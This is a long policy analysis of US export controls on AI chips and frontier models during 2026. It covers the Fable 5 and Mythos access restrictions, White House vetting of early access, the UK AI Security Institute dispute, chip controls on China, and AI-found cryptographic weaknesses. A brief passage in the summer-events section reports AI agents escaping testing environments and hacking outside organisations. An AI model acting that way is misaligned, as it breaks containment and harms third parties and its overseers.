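The company had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. But the filter blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers everywhere got back a slightly less useful model. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the case for cutting off access worldwide while Anthropic improved them is weaker.

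Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for this and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that on the day Lutnick signed the letter, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. That comparison is hard to reconcile with releasing one of them to the public the next morning, even with better safeguards.

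### From one directive to a vetting system

On 26 June, without a government directive, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, its most powerful model, to about 20 partners. It had planned a broader launch, but the government asked it to start with a small group, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that officials had approved each partner, which would give Washington much more control.

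OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners around the world. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, after a 13-day delay.

In mid-July, CNBC reported that the White House was starting to choose which organisations could have early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a programme called Gold Eagle would take this decision away from the developers, which had previously chosen their own early users through Anthropic's Glasswing and a similar OpenAI scheme called Daybreak. A White House official replied that "decisions on timing and scope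 of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*.

Both accounts could be accurate, since a company may be legally free to refuse a request and still be afraid to. Kessler made the threat fairly plain to Congress that same week. The executive order does not require companies to follow the route it sets out, but he said they now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not.

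On 4 August, officials showed the testing framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. According to Fortune (2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the public still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

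The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported. A coalition of groups from the left and the right had by then called for its release. Officials also largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). That gave the big companies a head start on rules that smaller ones couldn't read.

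Foreign companies were in an even worse position. The Diffusion Rule's terms had at least been public, but a bank in Warsaw that wanted early access to a cybersecurity model in September 2026 had no published criteria to meet and could not tell whether foreign banks were eligible.

Events that summer gave officials better reasons to worry about the models than the June weakness had. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments and broken into outside organisations. These incidents are strong arguments for testing models more carefully before release, but a ban on foreign users would not have prevented any of them, because the developers were running the models themselves.

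### Britain waits for an American review

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the leading American developers had let it test their models before release, though it had no legal right to do so. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that on 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 in advance, the first time Anthropic had left it out.

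Anthropic did not explain why. Its launch announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was coordinating with the government to add international partners. The British government responded mildly. A spokesperson said that the institute had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release and that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

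This looked less like one company's decision after 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both developers not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Trump had met Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, two days before the report appeared.

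A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. Asked why the United States should go first, the official replied, "Because they're American companies." The official said this had been US policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy was quite new, since the executive order was less than four months old. The order asked for early access only from developers who volunteered.

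The security argument for a short American head start is reasonable when the recipient is a foreign bank or power company. It is much weaker for the British institute, whose job is to find dangerous weaknesses and report them. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the spring, and delaying its work means fewer experts examine a model before release. The main benefit to the United States seems to be that American officials learn what a model can do before British ones.

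The White House had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to reports in The Telegraph cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The British government was preparing to press for tougher security measures and international regulation of AI. As in June, an ally had regained access fairly quickly, but only because Washington changed its mind.

### The position in December 2026

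The nationality ban is no longer in effect, and the public can buy models newer than the ones it covered. Anthropic sells *Claude Fable 5.2* to individuals and businesses at a lower price than its predecessor. BIS no longer has any published control aimed specifically at AI models.

The US government can do the same thing again. Lutnick's right to reimpose the requirement on Anthropic had no end date, and BIS can send a similar letter to any other developer. Because these letters are confidential, outsiders cannot be sure whether it has already done so.

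### Did the directive rank countries?

The June directive treated allies worse than any of the chip rules had. The Diffusion Rule had favoured close allies such as Britain and Japan and given companies four months to comply. In June, the Commerce Department treated a hospital in Manchester the same as a military intelligence service in Beijing, and both lost access within hours. Some European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch".

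No foreign government had a right to be heard, either before the decision or during the talks that reversed it. Anthropic had no formal right to be heard either, but it could send engineers to Washington to go through the problem with government specialists. The EU had nothing similar to offer. Chatham House reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access days later in a dispute it was not part of.

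G7 leaders met during the ban, with Amodei attending, and there was talk of a scheme for "trusted partners", but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive itself. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should be part of the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The Emirates had negotiated successfully for chips, but this gave them no say over models.

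There are good reasons not to read much about the hierarchy into this episode. The government was responding to a specific weakness in one product, access returned in less than three weeks, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. American users lost Fable 5 at the same moment as everyone else, and access returned for everyone on the same day. Lutnick reportedly said that taking the models offline was the goal, which supports this reading. The executive order had disclaimed any power to license models, so export law may simply have been the quickest way to force a recall, and the wording about foreigners may have been there only to make that law apply.

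For Fable 5, that explanation is mostly convincing. A government that wanted to keep the model for Americans would have given Anthropic time to build a nationality check, and would not have let access resume worldwide on 1 July. The directive still showed allies how little protection they had, but it did not leave them with a worse model than Americans had for any length of time.

The recall explanation fits Mythos much less well. Selected US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while foreign partners were still waiting when the controls ended. Mythos 5.1 was then available at first only to US organisations, although no public directive required this. The executive order makes this sequence normal by giving the US government access first and a say in who gets it next.

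The lag so far is probably weeks or a few months, which would hardly matter for most uses of AI. It matters more for a model that finds flaws in software, because a defender who receives it late has to leave those flaws unrepaired until it arrives. If each new generation reaches American defenders first, allies will fall behind again with every release, even if they eventually receive every model.

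## How strong is the security case for restriction?

Governments have at least four security reasons for restricting AI. Each has its own premises, and each would justify a different kind of restriction.

| Argument | Premises | Restriction it would justify | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military lead | Frontier AI strengthens armed forces. Building and running it takes a lot of compute. Controls can deny a rival enough compute to matter. | Limits on chips, chipmaking machines and rented compute | China and its companies |
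| Dangerous capability | AI could help terrorists and criminals make pathogens or attack power grids. Threats of retaliation do not reliably deter them. They cannot build such AI themselves. | Safeguards, customer checks and secure weights | Unvetted users in any country, including the United States |
| Time for defenders | A new model can find weaknesses in systems that everyone uses. Defenders can fix them if they hear first. Attackers will not find them in the meantime. | A delay that ends when the repairs are done | Everyone except the defenders |
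| Theft | Whoever copies a model gets its abilities cheaply. Nobody can take the copy back. | Security rules for anyone holding weights, and monitoring for distillation | Thieves, and careless operators in any country |

Only the military argument is about a specific country, China. To justify limiting what Poland or Kenya can have, a government needs a further premise, usually that chips or models would leak from those countries to someone dangerous.

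### Do chip controls slow China?

The military argument fails if the controls don't hold China back. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. This doesn't show that the controls work, because Chinese developers might have lagged without them, given that American companies started earlier and had more money.

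Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, doubt that hardware limits do much. They point out that Chinese companies trained two state-of-the-art models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with US export rules. The DeepSeek example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company used Nvidia's H800, which escaped the 2022 rule in the same way as the A800 until BIS closed that route. DeepSeek's success therefore mostly shows that the rule was badly drafted. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money never had been.

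Smuggling weakens the controls further. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its central estimate was 140,000, almost three times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country import over three years. The wide range suggests that nobody in Washington knew how well the controls were working.

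Renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres may have mattered even more, since it was legal. In November, The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, the Chinese developer that had released Kimi K3 in July 2026, expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to those chips.

That would put Moonshot's releases about six months apart now, so its newest model is three months old on average. If releases were a year apart, the average age would be six months. Moonshot would then be about three months further behind on average, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. The November rule may set Moonshot back by less than that, because BIS can still license data centres that serve Chinese customers.

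Moonshot has reason to exaggerate the problem to discourage the rule, and reason to play it down to reassure investors. But its reported forecast is the most direct evidence of the controls' effect, since it compares the same company with and without the chips. Together with Liang's complaint, it suggests that controls delay Chinese developers by months rather than years, and that the delay is longer when the controls cover renting chips as well as buying them.

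The lag between the best models may also understate the effect. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a country's power will depend on how many chips it has to run AI as well as how good its models are. On their view, a Chinese model could equal an American one and still be less useful to an army that could run only a tenth as many copies.

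"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage in AI would try to sabotage the rival's projects, first by hacking and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If the argument is right, chip controls are safest when they give the United States a modest lead, and become dangerous if that lead grows too large.

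### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on deterrence for great powers. For "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, they propose nonproliferation, because such groups are less predictable and governments have to limit what they can do. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and both are physical, so they can be counted and tracked. Compute also largely determines what an AI model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. They cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute a developer uses and a model's scores on standard tests.

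Under their scheme, a seller would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with good records might earn an exemption if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips were still there, and officials would verify that obsolete chips had gone out of use.

The comparison with uranium fits training a model better than running one. No terrorist group is likely to train a frontier model, with or without export controls. But a group that obtained the weights of a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 could run it on a single server with eight H200s, which inspectors looking for large clusters would probably miss. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen.

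The other two parts of the plan, protecting weights from theft and building models that refuse dangerous requests, look more useful against terrorists, and neither requires a government to rank countries.

Gupta and Reddie argue that compute does not measure danger. A compute threshold restricts large models even when they are harmless, and it misses small military systems. Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, can be used to train software to spot radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers, which also takes little computing power.

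Gupta and Reddie conclude that thresholds restrict access according to capital rather than demonstrated risk. A large company can pay for secure buildings, reports and outside evaluators, while a small laboratory often can't. They want governments to define weaponisation by a system's effects and to test regularly what systems can do, considering data and algorithms as well as compute. They also blame the lack of a definition for Washington's changes of policy. Because no one had specified the danger, the government could allow H200s into China without showing that it had passed.

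This is a strong objection to using chip counts as a general measure of military danger, but it does not show that compute is irrelevant. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that leading American developers had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. Compute seems to be one of the main limits on that danger. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to test for dangerous abilities. It is a poor way to decide how many chips a country should have, because 50,000 chips divided among banks and hospitals pose a different risk from 50,000 chips training one model.

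### Does diversion justify limits on other countries?

Diversion is supposed to extend the military argument from China to any country that chips might pass through on the way there. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and then illegally reroutes them to China. (China is a great power, so this example supports the military argument better than the one about terrorists.)

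The smuggling estimates show that diversion is a real danger. But the remedy in the same paper is to inspect the facility and punish the offender, which doesn't require capping how many chips Singapore may have. Diversion justifies conditions on a sale, such as checks on the buyer, proof of where the chips are and penalties for losing them. It justifies refusing the sale only where officials can't make those checks or the local government helps people evade them.

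By that standard, the five countries in the November 2026 rule are a more defensible target than the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, which capped Poland and Switzerland along with Singapore. The case for capping a poor country is weaker still. Kenya has few large data centres, so an order for thousands of advanced chips would stand out and BIS could investigate it. If Congress requires chips to report their location, as the Chip Security Act proposes, officials will have less reason to judge a buyer by its country.

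Diversion is hardly a reason to restrict hosted models, because a British hospital that uses a model over the internet has nothing to re-export. Someone could misuse the hospital's account for distillation, but the developer can watch for an unusual volume of questions and close the account. That risk depends on how each customer uses the model, and it also exists with customers in Ohio.

### Where would a thief look?

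A spy who wants a frontier model would start with the company that made it. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. VandeHei notes that developers are responsible for their own security, and that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work on encryption. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or Slack, an office messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

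If so, the theft argument mainly supports security requirements for American developers. It also supports strict conditions on storing weights abroad, since every additional copy is another target. But those conditions should be the same in Texas as in Abu Dhabi unless the local government is a likely thief. Keeping foreigners from using a hosted model does little to protect its weights.

### Buying time for defenders

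The argument from time became more urgent during 2026. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The next week, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but to limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. This plan is close to what the argument recommends, since it delays public access only to the most dangerous abilities.

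A harder test came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries separately in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update that keeps the same algorithm cannot remove them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

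Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, but the December discoveries did, so the companies withheld the details.

### Who heard first?

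VandeHei, who does not name his sources, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been discussing their progress with the NSA and CAISI since the summer. He writes that the administration asked them to pause the work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA has reportedly disputed that it asked for a pause.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but would not identify the algorithms. Whitehouse and the companies did not mention briefing any other government.

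The public heard about the problem on 2 December, when the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that the weaknesses do not affect. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the switch the same day. A bank in Warsaw could therefore learn that something was wrong and what to install instead, but not which of its systems were most exposed.

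### Does secrecy buy enough time?

In the cryptography case, withholding the method is easy to justify because it hinders attackers far more than defenders, who don't need it. The replacement standards are public, and the Polish bank can adopt them without seeing the attack. This differs from the restrictions on Mythos, where foreign defenders needed the model itself to find the flaws in their software.

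How long the secret will last is much less certain. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Mathematicians can rediscover a theorem independently, whereas a spy would have to steal a model's weights. Two companies have already made such discoveries separately, and by announcing them they told everyone else that there was something to find. The companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs".

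Goldwasser welcomes coordination between AI developers, security agencies and cryptographers, and accepts that they may need time before disclosing a flaw. She objects to slowing the research, because adversaries would continue theirs. This argument counts against the reported request for a pause, but not against withholding the method.

If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, as estimated, and the Americans made their discoveries around the end of the summer, a Chinese model might find the same weaknesses by the spring of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, with critical ones done earlier, so they might be just in time. Under Britain's timetable, its highest-priority systems would move by the end of 2030, which could be more than three years too late. Migration also can't protect encrypted messages that an intelligence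 agency has already recorded.

This estimate could be off by a year or more in either direction. An average across general tests may not apply to cryptography, and China might steal the work. But if finding or exploiting these weaknesses takes a lot of compute, as the developers' reported comments suggest, chip controls would delay Chinese attackers further. In this case, the military argument and the argument from time would both be reasons to restrict China's compute, but neither is a reason to keep France from knowing which algorithms to replace first.

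Vague warnings also cause confusion and alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and a US official felt the need to say that people didn't have to hoard food. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting to communicate. If officials had waited until they could name the algorithms, they might have caused less alarm, but other organisations would have started their repairs later.

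The NSA was also the first to learn of weaknesses in cryptography that other countries use. This matters because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American networks. There is no public evidence that it has exploited the weaknesses, but a foreign government could reasonably see the American head start as a threat to its own secrets, even if the United States uses the time only for repairs.

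The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering further restrictions. It may require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI. The US government ordinarily grants clearances only to American citizens, so a clearance requirement would exclude foreign researchers, including those already working at American companies, even after the need for secrecy had passed.

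### Which arguments hold up?

The military argument is the best-supported one for restricting chips. Compute matters for at least some military uses, China's developers appear to be constrained by the shortage, and the delay seems long enough to be useful in cyber defence. The argument supports restrictions on China, including on its access to rented chips, and checks on buyers elsewhere, but not national caps for countries with no record of diversion. It is hard to reconcile with licensing H200s for China.

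The best-supported argument for restricting models is that it gives defenders time, but this applies only to specific abilities that attackers could use before defenders are ready. Theft is a better reason for controlling weights, but it justifies fixing weak security more than restricting foreign users. A restriction meant to give defenders time should have an end date, or at least a condition for ending it, and should give early access to whoever has to make the repairs. The June directive had no end date, and Mythos 5.1 went first to US organisations, even though attackers may reach American systems by first breaking into a Polish hospital.

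## Do the controls entrench the hierarchy, or would it exist without them?

Much of the hierarchy is older than the controls. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before BIS first restricted AI chips, and the model led the field when it came out the following spring. Before the restrictions, Chinese companies could buy the same Nvidia processors. American developers were ahead because they had started early and could raise more money. The controls can only have entrenched the hierarchy by widening an existing lead, and they have widened it far more over China than over Britain or Kenya.

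### Where the chips were before most controls

A census of cloud data centres from October 2023 comes closest to showing what the world would look like without controls. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, to list every "cloud region" (a cluster of linked data centres near a particular city) and the Nvidia chips customers could rent there.

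The six companies had regions in 39 countries, and 30 of those countries offered AI chips. China had 27 regions with AI chips, the United States 22 and the rest of the world 52. The American regions had much newer hardware. Eight of them offered the H100, then Nvidia's most powerful chip. The only other region that offered it was in the Netherlands.

The researchers called countries with chips good enough to train models the "Compute North". Besides the United States and China, this group had 15 members, all rich except India. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had only the V100, a chip from 2017 that is adequate for running models but slow for training them. Taiwan was in this group, although TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there. Every other country was in the "Compute Desert", with no AI chips to rent from these companies.

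US controls explain why no Chinese region offered the H100, but not why Brazil, Mexico and South Africa had old chips, since they could import as many new ones as they could pay for. The researchers interviewed ten experts, who suggested commercial reasons. The first companies training large models were American, so cloud companies put their best chips near them. A few huge clusters are more useful for training than many small ones, and developers elsewhere could send their work to the United States with little loss of speed. But when people use a trained model, distance can matter more. A voice assistant, for example, feels slow if its server is on another continent, so cloud companies spread the older chips more widely.

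The census counted regions rather than chips, and it left out private clusters and Google's own processors. The experts thought better data would make the American lead look bigger. In a related paper, *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins conclude that where cloud companies build depends more on economic forces and the interests of third countries than on the rivalry between the US and China.

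### Who has the compute, the models and the users now

A later study from Oxford and Aalto universities, *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), extended the count to nine cloud companies with about 70 per cent of the market. It found AI chips in 33 countries, of which 24 could train models and nine could only run them, according to Digitpatrox's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only one in South America. The two counts aren't strictly comparable because the second covers more companies, but they suggest that more of the countries with AI compute can now use it for training, while most of the world still has none.

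Cloud regions show where customers can rent chips, but not how many chips there are. To count them, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and adds the chips China makes for itself. The method works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most cross a border on the way to buyers. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

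American companies own an even larger share of the world's AI compute than the United States hosts. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate measures chips in H100 equivalents, based on their speed on 8-bit numbers, and misses some smaller owners. Other American companies, such as xAI, also own large clusters. Some of the five companies' chips are in countries like Malaysia and Ireland, which can tax and inspect the data centres, but the owners are also subject to US law.

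Model building is about as concentrated. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch's database of notable models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, cites an estimate that American developers built about 70 per cent of the most compute-intensive language models of recent years.

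Figures on use are rougher. Besides the United Nations estimate that about 5 per cent of people use AI in many low-income countries, Ereli cites an International Monetary Fund index of countries' readiness for AI, which covers infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Low-income countries average less than half the score of high-income ones. Neither figure shows how much AI people use or how good it is. In the United Nations estimate, a student with a free chatbot may count the same as an engineer directing a hundred agents.

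### How much do controls add to China's gap?

Money could explain most of the gap between the United States and China. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings. Microsoft's spending is therefore roughly four and a half times Alibaba's a year, compared with a national compute gap of about seven to one. The difference is larger on other measures. Private investors put 8.7 times as much into American AI as into Chinese AI in 2023, Ereli notes, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

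But spending depends partly on the controls. A Chinese company has less reason to raise money for chips that nobody may sell to it, and a company short of chips has less to sell to customers. The Chinese state could also pay for a great deal of hardware if it were available. Adamson, Khan and colleagues point out in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that China produces more science and engineering PhDs than the United States, has several times as much electricity generating capacity and can use the same public internet data. They see chips as the main thing China lacks. This is consistent with the DeepSeek founder's remark that money has never been the company's problem.

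The quality of China's chips is a clearer sign of the controls' effect. 何 reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, so the average chip in China must be about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Lack of money alone would have left China with fewer chips, but not necessarily worse ones. Smuggling has weakened the controls, so stricter enforcement would have had a bigger effect. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, around a third of China's compute.

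Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* models what two US policies would do to the gap between the compute installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese companies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies could rent chips from American cloud companies. Under the tighter one, Washington would enforce its limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The gap would peak at seven to one in 2027 under the first policy and reach twelve to one that year under the second. By 2030 it would also depend on how many chips China could make:

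| US policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows quickly | Gap in 2030 if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Tighter | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Both are hypothetical scenarios, and neither describes a world without controls. They suggest that controls on chips matter most if China can't make its own. That depends largely on the controls on chipmaking machines and memory, which get much less attention. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, but that this could be delayed until the late 2030s if enforcement is strict and extends to key equipment and components.

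By the definition used here, the controls very probably entrench China's position. They widen the gap, and the equipment controls make that position harder to leave. Without the controls, the American lead would still exist but would probably be smaller. With chips of the H200's generation, Chinese developers could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50 per cent more money, according to an estimate by the Washington think tank IFP, and Beijing could afford the difference.

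### Allies and poorer countries

Chip controls have barely reduced the compute available to America's closest allies. In the 2023 census, Britain, France and Japan each had as many regions with the A100, the best chip before the H100, as with the older V100. They have rarely needed licences since. Their problem is that they have no companies on the scale of Microsoft or OpenAI. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* describes a large literature in which researchers conclude that no economy besides the United States and China could plausibly assemble the chip factories, models and data centres needed for full independence.

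Controls add more to the American advantage in deciding who may use AI, though some of that advantage would exist without them. The Cloud Act of 2018, for example, lets US law enforcement demand data that American companies hold in any country. Export controls go further because they can stop the service itself, as Britain and the EU discovered in June.

The controls have no clear effect on present access to chips in the poorest countries, where the main obstacles are shortages of electricity and capital. Kenya could have bought far more chips than it did at every point since 2022, and even the Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer purchase a limited quantity without a licence.

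Gupta and Reddie argue that compute limits amount to "enforced technological underdevelopment" in the Global South, because they keep local developers from building models and force them to depend on foreign services. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar concern from a two-day workshop of academics, officials and people from industry, held in Europe in early 2025. Participants thought capital costs and export controls together excluded smaller economies from shaping AI. At the time, the Diffusion Rule was new and its caps were due to take effect within months.

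BIS never enforced those caps, so this argument is mostly about what could have happened. It is stronger for middle-income countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which have the money and electricity for large clusters and now need licences for advanced chips. In Kenya the controls might begin to matter in ten years, if the country has solved its other problems by then. Controls on China may have helped other buyers a little, because Nvidia had more chips to sell elsewhere, though American cloud companies were best able to buy them.

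### Why a fixed lag can mean a growing gap

The effect of a control also depends on how fast AI improves. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into a single score, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a country always receives frontier models six months late, its models will be behind by:

14 points a year × 0.5 years = 7 points

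If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the same delay leaves the country 14 points behind. The gap grows even though the control is no tighter, because models improve more during the delay.

This applies most directly when an official sets the delay. If the US government has a new model for 30 days before its partners do, those 30 days will cover more progress each year that AI research speeds up. The same is true of a licence that takes BIS four months to process. It applies less well to Chinese developers, who set their own pace. If AI tools speed up their work as much as their rivals', they will need less time to reproduce each advance. The gap in points could then stay the same while the lag in months shrinks.

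Compute can be converted into a lag too. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If American compute grew at that rate, a country with a seventh as much is where the United States was about 20 months ago:

ln 7 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 1.6 years

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage at about nine to one. Yet Chinese models trail by only about seven months. Chinese developers have evidently made up much of the difference by copying, by using chips more efficiently or by concentrating them on a few training runs. The lag in models alone therefore understates how far behind China is. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in whether people can get AI agents, how good the agents are and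 how many they can run. Of the three, China's shortage of compute most affects how many agents people can run.

### When would a lead compound?

So far the follower has been falling behind only because everyone is moving faster. A lead compounds when being ahead helps the leader pull further ahead. Some of this already happens through money. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* describes how American developers earn more, so they can buy more chips and hire more researchers, including many from China who want access to that compute.

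AI that does AI research could make the effect much stronger. A developer with more compute can run more experiments and more automated researchers at once, which produces a better model sooner. That model then speeds up the next round of research. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because some research steps have to wait for others.

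Suppose the Chinese developer improves by 14 points a year and starts 7 points behind. At 1.9 times that speed, the American developer improves by 26.6 points, so after a year the gap is:

7 + 26.6 − 14 = 19.6 points

At the follower's own pace, that is a lag of about 17 months, up from six. The example leaves out the further gain from having better AI researchers, which would widen the gap, and assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

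That last assumption has been wrong so far. Despite the shortage of chips, China's lag has fluctuated since 2023 rather than growing steadily. Researchers publish methods and change jobs, and developers can distil a rival's model or study an open one. Parrack warns that theft of a model's weights could erase much of the American lead overnight. As long as copying is much faster than inventing, the lag can't grow much beyond the time it takes to copy.

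Cheaper training also helps followers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated in an earlier forecast that the cost of training a model to any given level was falling about a thousandfold every five years, so a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $1 million five years later. But part of that fall comes from better chips, and CNAS warned that countries without access to them would quickly be priced out of frontier research. And if every developer becomes twice as efficient, one with ten times the compute of another keeps its tenfold advantage. Epoch AI points out that a new method narrows the gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot.

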